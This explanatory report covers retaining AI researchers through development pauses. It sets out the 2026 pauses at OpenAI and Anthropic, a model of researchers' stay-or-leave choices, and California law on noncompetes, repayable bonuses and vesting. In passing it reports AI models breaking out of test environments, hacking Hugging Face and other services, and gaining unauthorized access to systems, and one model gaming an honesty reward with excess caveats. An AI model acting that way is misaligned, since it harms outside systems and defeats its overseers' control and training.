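# Keeping AI researchers through a development pause: retention pay, deferred equity, garden leave and moves to safety work

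## What a pause is, and what a developer loses when researchers leave

In a pause, an AI developer deliberately stops some or all training or testing of its most capable models. A pause may last days or years. Developers have paused to repair security flaws, to find out why a model behaved as it did, and to build safeguards that a stronger model will need. In 2026, two of the leading American developers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), each halted parts of their work more than once.

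A pause stops part of the staff's work while they remain employed. It most affects capabilities researchers, who work on making models more able rather than safer or better measured. They can resign, and a rival that has not paused has strong reason to hire them. If many leave, the developer ends its pause with a weaker team, and some of the work it meant to halt continues at another company. Besides the technical problem, a developer that wants to pause therefore has the fairly ordinary personnel problem of keeping very employable people while the work they came to do is on hold.

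### What a developer can halt

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data by predicting what comes next. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Staff also run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves. Running a model for any purpose is called inference. A developer can stop any of these activities without stopping the others.

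The narrowest pause holds back a single training run. The researchers who planned the run lose their main project but can still run smaller experiments. A developer can also halt one class of work across its models, such as evaluations of hacking ability, which stops only the teams responsible for that work. The widest pause halts all training of the most capable models and affects most capabilities researchers at once.

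How a pause ends matters to staff about as much as how broad it is. Some pauses end on a set date, while others end when a condition is met, such as new safeguards passing their tests. In the second case, nobody can tell a researcher with an outside offer how long the pause will last.

People in the field do not always use "pause" this way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and argued for slowing down instead. He meant AI development as a whole. Anthropic had meanwhile deliberately delayed a training run, which is a small pause in the sense used here.

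### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In April it nonetheless froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its staff had been producing RL environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, which can teach a model to hide that reasoning. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze was milder than a halt to training, but it interrupted the normal work of the people who built the environments.

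The summer's pauses followed a security breach. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped inference of its frontier models in research clusters wherever it could involve executing code or using tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. On 7 August, OpenAI also paused any work on Astra, its next model, that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

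OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives the fullest account. The company had halted RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that OpenAI did not respond to reporters' questions about when the two weeks had begun. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

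On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. It paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped RL in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Anthropic wrote that by 31 August the evaluations and most of the RL were running again, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or improved monitoring software.

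OpenAI's widest halt came in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A Norwegian report, Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, instead tied the halt to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It also reported that OpenAI would not restart until it was confident in new safeguards, and that the company expected to need further pauses as the technology develops. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the start of the halt to 20 September and gives OpenAI's count of eleven days.

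OpenAI has made it much easier to stop a single workload since July. Its Control Room system gives every research job an identifier and can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Small pauses will probably become more common as a result.

In its most recent pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the decision on 30 November. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make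 up some of the lost time, though far from all of it (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). The delay will grow if the safety and security work falls short in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reports that the company has also held back general releases of new frontier models, which keeps them from customers but doesn't stop training.

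An outsider cannot easily tell such a delay from the normal gap between two runs. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. One reason to doubt this is that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, which a company in a routine gap would have little reason to do.

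In early December 2026, OpenAI was training frontier models again and Anthropic's next pretraining run was still on hold. All of these halts were short, and a halt of eleven days, or even six weeks, gives researchers little reason to resign. A year-long pause would strain a team far more, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows how researchers would respond to one.

### What leaves with a researcher

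Know-how is what a person can take to a new employer in memory and skill, whether or not the law protects it. In AI research, it includes unpublished methods, such as ways of filtering data, reward designs, and settings that keep a large training run stable. A researcher who has used such a method can rebuild it without the code. Even knowing that the method works at full scale is valuable, because finding that out may have taken months of expensive computing.

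Failed experiments are worth nearly as much, and developers publish far fewer of them. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive caveats to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's published account is one paragraph long. The people involved presumably know much more, such as which environments caused the habit, how early the signs appeared and which fixes failed. A rival that hires one of them can avoid the same mistake.

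The developer also loses skill in running large training jobs. A frontier run uses an enormous number of chips for a long time. Chips fail, software breaks, and the measures of progress sometimes jump for no obvious reason. Somebody has to decide whether to carry on, change a setting or go back to an earlier saved copy, and every wrong guess is expensive. People learn this mostly by doing it, and very few organisations run jobs of that size, so few people with the skill are available to hire.

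The first departure from a team is a bigger loss than it appears, because colleagues can follow. A senior researcher knows who on the team is good and who is restless, and can vouch for the new employer to both. When several people move together, they bring a division of labour and working habits that a rival would otherwise need time to build.

A rival that has not paused can immediately use what departing researchers know, while the paused developer cannot use it on the halted work. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a developer leads a rival by three months, or about thirteen weeks, and pauses for six. The pause alone takes up nearly half the lead. If the researchers who leave during it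 save the rival another three weeks of trial and error, more than two thirds of the lead is gone.

The three weeks are invented for the example, and the true figure is hard to know. A rival may already have found the same method. Some know-how only works with the former employer's code and machines, and all of it becomes less useful as methods change. Still, losing staff adds to the disadvantage a developer already faces by pausing alone. According to a report that Fudan University summarised, a single laboratory that halts while its competitors advance will fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims.

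Departures can also make the pause longer. During its April freeze, Anthropic asked the owners of its RL environments to test and fix what they had built. OpenAI's restart in August depended on moving workloads one by one into more secure systems. The people who built a system are often the best able to do this work, and if they leave, the developer has to wait for someone else to learn how it works.

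A developer can protect its files by limiting who opens them, recording every download and ending a leaver's access within minutes. In 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges that year. These controls don't stop researchers from using what they remember. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed can avoid proposing it at the next company without transferring a file or leaving a record in a log. Trade secret law protects some of what people remember, but the former employer usually has to show that somebody used or disclosed it, and an experiment that nobody ran leaves very little evidence.

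### The four tools, and how vesting works

A developer cannot stop departing researchers from taking what they know with them, so it has to give them reasons to stay, or at least delay their arrival at a rival. It can use retention pay, deferred equity, garden leave and moves to safety work.

- A retention bonus is a payment that an employee receives on condition of staying until a set date or event.
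- Unvested stock is stock that the company has granted but that the employee loses by leaving too early.
- Garden leave is a period in which a departing employee draws pay, does no work and may not start elsewhere.
- Redeployment moves staff from the paused work to other work at the same employer, such as safety, security or evaluation.

Vesting is the schedule by which granted stock becomes the employee's own. Technology companies often grant stock as restricted stock units (RSUs), each of which is a promise to deliver one share once the vesting conditions are met. For example, a researcher might receive 4,800 RSUs on a four-year schedule. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest every month after that. A researcher who resigns after eighteen months keeps 1,800 shares and loses the other 3,000, worth $300,000 at $100 a share.

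The amount a researcher gives up by leaving shrinks every month as more shares vest, unless the company makes a new grant, and it moves with the share price. Anthropic reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and had settled at around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, Scripps News reported. For a researcher whose unvested stock was worth $300,000 at the peak, that 35% fall would have cut the cost of leaving to $195,000 in under two weeks, with no change in the vesting schedule. A rival can also offer a buy-out, a payment that replaces the stock or bonus a recruit gives up.

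Geography limits what a developer can do to keep its researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south, and much of the frontier research workforce lives in between, so researchers there can change employers without moving house. California law also voids noncompetes, the contract terms that elsewhere can bar a former employee from working for a competitor. A developer there mostly has to make staying worth more than a rival's offer.

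## Working out who is likely to leave

A developer has to work out who might leave before it spends money on keeping people. That depends on what each person would give up and gain by leaving. If the developer tried to outbid every rival for every employee, it would soon run short of money, and much of what it spent would go to people who never meant to leave.

### The choice a researcher faces

In simplified form, a researcher stays if

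P + W > R + V − C

P is the pay that depends on staying, mainly unvested stock and any retention bonus. W is the value the researcher places on the work and the employer. R is the rival's pay, including any buy-out, and V is the value the researcher places on the work there. C represents the drawbacks of moving, such as spending months learning new systems and losing good colleagues. W and V are measured by how much less pay the researcher would accept to do the work.

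Suppose a researcher looks two years ahead when deciding whether to leave. The figures here are invented and omit salaries, which are assumed to be the same at both companies. She has $4 million of unvested stock and values her current work at $1.5 million. A rival offers her $4.5 million, she values its work at $1 million, and moving would cost her $500,000. Staying is worth $5.5 million to her and leaving is worth $5 million, so she stays.

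Now her employer pauses development, and her work is worth nothing to her while it is on hold. A six-week pause costs her six of the next 104 weeks, or about $87,000, and she still stays. A one-year pause costs her $750,000, which reduces the value of staying to $4.75 million, and she leaves.

A pause changes the terms differently for different people. W falls most for the researchers who planned the halted runs. Engineers who keep the computing clusters running have much the same job as before. For a researcher who thinks the company has been moving too fast, W may well rise. P falls for everyone with unvested stock if investors dislike the pause. In the example, a one-eighth drop in the share price would eliminate the researcher's original $500,000 margin even if her own project continued. R may rise because recruiters will also know about the pause. C falls once a few colleagues have left,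 since anyone who follows them will have friends at the new company.

Nobody can observe W directly, but people reveal something about it when they turn down money. In 2025, Meta made very large offers to researchers at other companies. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match them and that its employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. For those who refused, their preference for Anthropic and the drawbacks of moving together outweighed the extra pay. Anthropic's staff may have changed since then. By August 2026, Amodei was worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission, according to a source in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

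### Whether a pause drives researchers away

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the fear of losing staff gives developers a strong reason never to pause. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) According to the post, a sudden pause would upset capabilities researchers most, because some would have to change roles and others would have little to do. They tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they can rally the rest of the workforce, and their knowledge and skills would help a rival most. The post argues that a company that paused anyway would lose staff to companies that didn't. This would be bad for safety in general, because it would help more companies reach dangerous capabilities, and any of them might fail to stop.

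The post compares the likely backlash to the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and about 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign. The comparison seems weak for the pauses of 2026, which the chief executives supported. It would fit much better if a board imposed a pause on an unwilling chief executive.

To make a pause easier on staff, the post recommends:

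- giving them early warning, perhaps through an internal prediction market (in which employees bet on the chance of a pause) and a formal notice when a pause is likely within a year
- keeping an up-to-date restructuring plan, so that fewer people are left without a role
- offering unhappy employees paid time off, for several years if necessary
- building a culture that honours small personal sacrifices for safety
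- agreeing with other companies to pause together.

Commenters added that companies should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and should consider buying back employees' shares. One suggested giving every employee a "pause role", meaning a project or team to join if a pause comes. Another LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, proposes telling each new hire that the company plans to pause one day and that their equity might lose much of its value. This warning would probably deter some of the recruits most likely to leave in a pause, which helps if the company can still hire enough people.

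The first post's author admits to not really knowing how these companies govern themselves, and argues from incentives rather than evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since paused several times while competing fiercely for staff, so the incentive is not strong enough to prevent short pauses, though it may partly explain why the pauses were short.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, made nearly the opposite claim in August 2026, that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without the pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Four prominent people who worked on safety or ethics had recently left: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had earlier led work on mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not establish that they left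 out of concern about safety. If they did, their departures support Freedman's claim about safety and ethics staff, but not about capabilities researchers.

Other evidence suggests that many researchers want more caution. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Jacob Coxon publicly attacked Anthropic's safety practices when he resigned in September, and that several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first if they want to keep top researchers. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post that the newsletter thezvi reproduced, she guessed that the petition's nearly 1,400 signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Even if her guess is right, about nine in ten did not sign. The petition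 also asked the government to act across the industry, so signing it does not show that someone wants their own employer to stop alone.

The two claims are compatible because they mostly concern different people. A pause could keep a safety team together while breaking up a pretraining team. Which effect is larger depends on how many safety and pretraining researchers a developer employs and how much a rival would gain from hiring them, so each developer has to assess its own staff.

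### Who has moved so far

The best-known comparison of laboratories comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year, as Dataconomy explained the measure. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the same ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025).

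The firm's next report, SignalFire (2026), has no retention figures for individual laboratories, but it puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9% a year. More recent figures for AI developers come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported how many people each company hired for every one who left. The table shows Zeki's figures beside SignalFire's, with a yearly loss calculated from the two-year figures, assuming people left at a steady rate.

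| Developer | Still employed after two years (2025 report) | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

Neither measure is quite attrition, because career profiles rarely show whether somebody resigned or was dismissed, and SignalFire counted employees of all kinds. SignalFire's figures are also old, covering only people who had joined by about May 2023. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering headcount has since grown by about 152% a year. At that rate a workforce grows sixteenfold in three years, so Anthropic's 80% figure describes a small minority of its current staff.

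Zeki's ratio depends heavily on hiring. If two companies each lose 10 researchers in a year, and one hires 110 while the other hires 20, their ratios are 11 to 1 and 2 to 1. A developer that stopped recruiting during a pause should track resignations directly, because its ratio would fall sharply even if no more people left than usual.

The most visible departures of 2026 were from Google DeepMind, and the explanations given for them don't involve a pause. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, left for Anthropic. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday. Two of Jumper's AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. Of everyone who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic,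 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons, including cash-heavy offers, the chance to get stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they listed, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Some researchers had joined for open-ended science and ended up working on products. Within a year, DeepMind had also reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors, and 13 of the 29 have left since the paper came out, though some may have gone before the reassignments. Still, DeepMind's case shows that W can fall a long way while a company is training at full speed, simply because the work has changed.

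Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had lost 13 of its 42 founding staff when Realtid published *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*. Several left soon after their first year, when the first part of their stock had probably vested. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives other possible reasons: larger rivals could pay more cash, offered stock that was easier to sell, and had more computing power. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff thought money mattered most, though an unclear product direction had also frustrated some people. Of these reasons, the lack of computing power most resembles the effect of a pause on capabilities researchers, who may still have the chips but can't use them for their main project.

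The timing of Luke Metz's move from OpenAI to Meta does not show that the pause caused it. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported the move on 24 August, six days after OpenAI announced its halt to RL, but gave no reason for it. Talks with Meta could easily have begun before the announcement, since such hires take time to arrange. When Metz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026, OpenAI said that hiring him and two colleagues had been in the works for several weeks. Lilian Weng, by contrast, was reportedly leaving Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI in early August, after the Hugging Face breach.

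Showing that a pause caused departures would require comparing resignations before and during the pause, both in the halted teams and in teams that carried on. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this from their own personnel records. Outsiders mostly see the departures of well-known researchers, who were changing employers long before any pause.

### Trust as a reason to leave

W includes trust in the employer, which matters more during a pause. Staff have to believe that the stated reason for stopping is the real one and that management will keep its promises about their future work.

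OpenAI strained that trust at the start of October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had been investigating a leak about the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. About a week before the firings, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent disappearing Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

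OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The company also said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

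The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak's job included working with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help. Balesni said he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang said she was told she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email, although she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year before. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

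Outsiders can't tell who is right from what either side has published, but retention depends on what the remaining staff believe. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute, but the fear is plausible. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would at least let staff know what is allowed. A leak investigation may protect some know-how, but if staff think it unfair, they also have a reason to leave, taking much more know-how with them. Firing safety researchers in a disputed case could also make capabilities researchers warier of moving into safety work.

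Researchers who distrust their employer can also stay and try to change it. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company says its policy follows what it sees in its technology. In 2026, the researchers who spoke publicly mostly used their leverage in favour of caution, whereas the LessWrong post assumed that influential researchers would use theirs against a pause. But a researcher who wants to get back to training models may never say so in public and may just accept an offer.

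### Whether automated research makes people less worth keeping

If AI systems take over much of the research, a developer might reasonably worry less about losing researchers. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued along these lines that paying people to sit out a pause keeps scarce talent off the market only until tens of thousands of newcomers learn the field, and that rivals can meanwhile use AI to replace people with computing power. On this view, retention pay becomes less effective each year.

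The hiring data are weak evidence for the opposite. Engineering hiring at the twelve large technology companies was 11% below its 2019 level, while overall hiring was down 25%, and SignalFire concluded that AI tools were making engineers more valuable. But most of these hires are ordinary software engineers rather than frontier researchers, and SignalFire cautions that engineering's share of hiring is rising because other jobs are shrinking faster.

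In a pause of weeks or months, automation probably makes a departure more damaging. A researcher who leaves for a rival can steer many AI agents away from approaches that failed, where previously they could only have advised a few colleagues. The rival's agents are still running, while a developer that has also halted internal inference, as OpenAI did in July, can't make full use of its own. Over several years the commenter may be right, because the rival's systems could rediscover most of what the researcher knows.

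Axios found that some researchers expect to lose bargaining power as AI systems do more of the work. Someone who expects only a few more years of very high pay would lose a lot by spending one of them on hold, and would find a large offer today more attractive than the same offer after the pause. Fear of automation could therefore increase departures during a pause, even if automation eventually makes each departure less damaging.

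### Drawing up the list

A developer can use the comparison to decide whom to approach, preferably before it announces a pause.

1. List the people whose know-how a rival would value most. Job titles are a poor guide. The list should include those who ran the halted training jobs, those who remember the failed experiments, and those whom colleagues would follow out of the door.
2. Estimate each person's outside offer. Recent offers to similar researchers are the best evidence, and the estimate should include a buy-out. Starting a company counts as an outside offer too: David Silver left DeepMind to found a startup that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.
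3. Ask each person what work they would accept during a pause, and how long they would be content to do it. Managers often guess this badly. Some researchers already have a safety project in mind that they never had time for, while others would rather take a few months off.
4. Compare the totals for pauses of different lengths, and start with the people who would do the most damage by leaving and whose margin is thin or negative.

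In the earlier example, the one-year pause made staying worth $250,000 less to the researcher than leaving. Suppose she would accept security work that she values half as much as her old project. A year of that work is worth $375,000 to her, so staying becomes worth $125,000 more than leaving, even without a bonus. If no available work interests her, the developer has to pay her more than $250,000 extra or expect her to leave.

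These estimates will be rough, because people exaggerate their outside offers when they want a raise, and many don't know what they would do until an offer arrives. The developer should redo the comparison when the share price moves sharply, when it extends the pause, or when somebody's close colleague resigns. It should also restrict access to the list, because a rival's recruiters could use it to decide whom to approach.

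## What the law allows an employer to do

In California, a developer can reward researchers for staying and, on certain conditions, recover a bonus from those who leave early, but it can't penalise them for joining a competitor. Most of these rules come from one short chapter of the state's Business and Professions Code and the judgments that interpret it. A bill that the governor signed in September 2026 rewrote part of that chapter, so much of the advice that law firms published a year earlier is now wrong.

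### California's ban on noncompetes

With a few exceptions, section 16600 voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. California has had this rule since 1872. Courts in many other states ask whether a noncompete is reasonable in its length, area and scope, but California courts don't apply that test to an employee's noncompete.

The leading judgment is *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards was a tax manager in the Los Angeles office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. His contract barred him from doing the same kind of work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving, and from serving any client of that office for a year. Andersen asked the California Supreme Court to allow restraints this narrow, arguing that Edwards could still practise his profession for other clients. The court refused, finding the statute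 unambiguous and leaving it to the legislature to add exceptions.

Since January 2024, California's section 16600, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), has required courts to read its ban on noncompetes broadly, in line with *Edwards*. A noncompete is void "no matter how narrowly tailored", so a developer gains nothing by narrowing the restriction. A clause that kept a researcher away from pretraining work at two named rivals for three months would be as void as a two-year ban on all AI work.

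Two other sections took effect at the same time. Section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract, which matters because employees may obey a clause that no court would enforce. Employers also had to notify affected staff individually in writing by 14 February 2024 that their noncompetes were void, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Section 16600.5 lets employees sue an employer that signs or tries to enforce a void contract, and employees who win recover their legal fees. None of the three sections changed in 2026, according to Vaquill's *California Non-Compete Section 16600 in 2026* (2026), a guide its publisher checked against the official text in October.

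The main exception is for people who sell a business. A founder who sells a startup to a larger developer can agree not to compete with the buyer, but the startup's employees can't be bound this way if they own none of it. Giving an employee a few shares and buying them back when the employee leaves is unlikely to bring the employee within the exception. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California appeal court treated such an arrangement as a sham designed to get round the ban.

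Since colleagues often follow the first person to leave, a developer may also want to stop leavers from recruiting their old team. In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), recruiters of travelling nurses had agreed not to solicit AMN's employees for at least a year after leaving. A California appeal court held the clause void because recruiting nurses was the recruiters' profession. It also doubted that *Loral v. Moyes* (1985), which had allowed such a clause, was still good law after *Edwards*, but noted that the defendant in *Moyes* had been an executive officer. A research director at an AI developer arguably resembles that executive more than a nurse recruiter, so it is unsettled whether the clause would be void for senior staff. Trying to enforce it is still risky, as the employer may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

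### Contracts signed in other states

If a researcher signs a noncompete in Boston under Massachusetts law and then takes a job in San Francisco, California law bars the former employer from trying to enforce it, even if the researcher worked for that employer entirely outside California. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a contract that is void under California law is unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". In the findings in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the legislature justified this reach by the state's interest in protecting people whom California employers want to hire, wherever they live.

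A noncompete from another state can still delay a move to California if the former employer gets to a sympathetic court first. In *DraftKings v. Hermalyn* (2024), an executive of the Massachusetts betting company DraftKings, who had worked from New Jersey and New York, joined a competitor's California subsidiary. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit applied Massachusetts law, as his contract required, because nothing showed that California's interest was materially greater than Massachusetts's. It upheld an order barring him from competing work throughout the United States.

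A developer in San Francisco can't easily use the same route against its own staff. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employee who mainly lives and works in the state can usually void a contract term that sends disputes to another state's courts or takes away the protection of California law. The exception is an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the contract, and some highly paid researchers can afford a lawyer. It is unclear whether the exception still helps an employer after section 16600.5. Greenberg Traurig's *California Claws Back* (2025) found no case that had settled how the two provisions fit together.

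### Bonuses that an employee must repay

Assembly Bill 692, which California passed in 2025, limits stay-or-pay terms, which make an employee repay money for leaving before a set date. Its backers were mainly concerned about training debts. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) cites debts of $4,000 to $30,000 and a survey in which nearly 40% of nurses who had started in the past decade had been subject to a training repayment term. But the law covers workers at every level of pay, so it also limits what a developer can agree with a researcher paid several million dollars a year.

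The law originally applied to contracts made from 1 January 2026, but a second bill, AB 1697, moved that date to 1 January 2027. LegiScan's *CA AB1697* (2026) records that the Assembly approved the final version by 68 votes to 6 and that the governor signed it on 30 September. The original restrictions have no effect during 2026, and pending claims under them are moot. The law therefore does not cover a repayment term signed in December 2026, though Rosenquist warned in *California's TRAP Reset* that an employee might still challenge it on other grounds. She also asked whether amending a 2026 agreement after the new year would create a new contract that the law covers. Until a court decides, a developer would be safer not to amend its 2026 agreements.

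For contracts made from 2027, an employer can't require a worker to pay a debt because the job has ended, and it can't impose a penalty, fee or cost for leaving. The ban explicitly covers charges for finding a replacement and for visa expenses, the second of which matters to developers that recruit internationally. There is an exception for a discretionary or unearned payment, such as a bonus, that isn't tied to specific job performance. The official text in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026) attaches five conditions:

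1. The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
2. The employer tells the employee of the right to consult a lawyer and allows at least five business days to do so before signing.
3. The employee owes no interest, and the amount to repay falls in proportion to the time served. The retention period can't exceed two years from the date of payment.
4. The employee can choose to receive the money at the end of the retention period instead, with no obligation to repay anything.
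5. The employee has to repay only after resigning or after dismissal for misconduct. An employer that lays someone off can't reclaim the bonus.

If a researcher receives $600,000 in advance for staying two years and resigns after nine months, she has 15 of the 24 months left to serve, so the employer can reclaim at most 15/24 of the bonus, or $375,000. If the employer instead abandons the halted project and lays her off at nine months, she keeps the full $600,000.

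The original exception covered only payments "at the outset of employment", so it included signing bonuses but not retention bonuses for existing employees. Greenberg Traurig concluded that an employer could not make an advance retention bonus repayable on any terms, and CHRO Association's *California Goes After Sign-On, Retention Clawbacks* (2025) called this the law's most alarming feature. AB 1697 deleted the words "at the outset of employment". Wilson Turner Kosmo's *2026 California Legislative Summary* (2026), written just before the governor signed the bill, explains that the exception would now also cover existing employees. A developer can therefore pay its current researchers a repayable retention bonus in advance, as long as it meets all five conditions.

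These conditions still limit what a developer can offer. Because of the two-year limit, one advance bonus can't hold anyone through a longer pause. Under the fourth condition, the employee chooses whether to take the payment in advance. Because the payment can't depend on specific job performance, a developer that wants to reward a team for finishing a security project should pay when the team finishes, rather than pay early and threaten to take the money back.

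A developer can avoid the problem by paying the bonus only on the retention date, or in instalments as the employee serves the time. An employee who leaves early then has nothing to repay. Greenberg Traurig suggested both methods when the rules were stricter, and they remain the easiest to administer.

Some other exceptions are of limited use to AI developers. One applies only to securities firms and insurers, which can make certain payments to their licensed representatives repayable under looser conditions. Another lets an employer reclaim up to 40 hours of advanced paid time off from somebody who resigns, which is too little to matter in a long pause. The exception for contracts to finance or buy a home is broader. It appears to let a developer lend a researcher the money for a house and require repayment on departure, though lending law would still apply.

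An employee who sues over an unlawful repayment term can recover actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For a developer offering six- or seven-figure bonuses, losing the right to repayment matters much more than the $5,000. If the term is void, a researcher can resign soon after receiving the bonus and keep it.

### Losing stock for leaving and losing it for competing

Unvested stock has much the same effect as a bonus paid at the end. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court considered a stockbroker who had chosen to take part of his pay as discounted shares. The shares vested after two years, and he agreed to forfeit them, along with the pay he had put towards them, if he resigned before then. He did resign early, and sued for unpaid wages. The court held that he had lost no earned wages, because staying for the two years was a condition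 of earning the shares.

An employer can therefore make unvested stock depend on continued employment, even if the sum is enormous and losing it makes leaving for a rival very expensive. But the employee must lose the stock whether she joins a rival, moves to a university or takes a year off.

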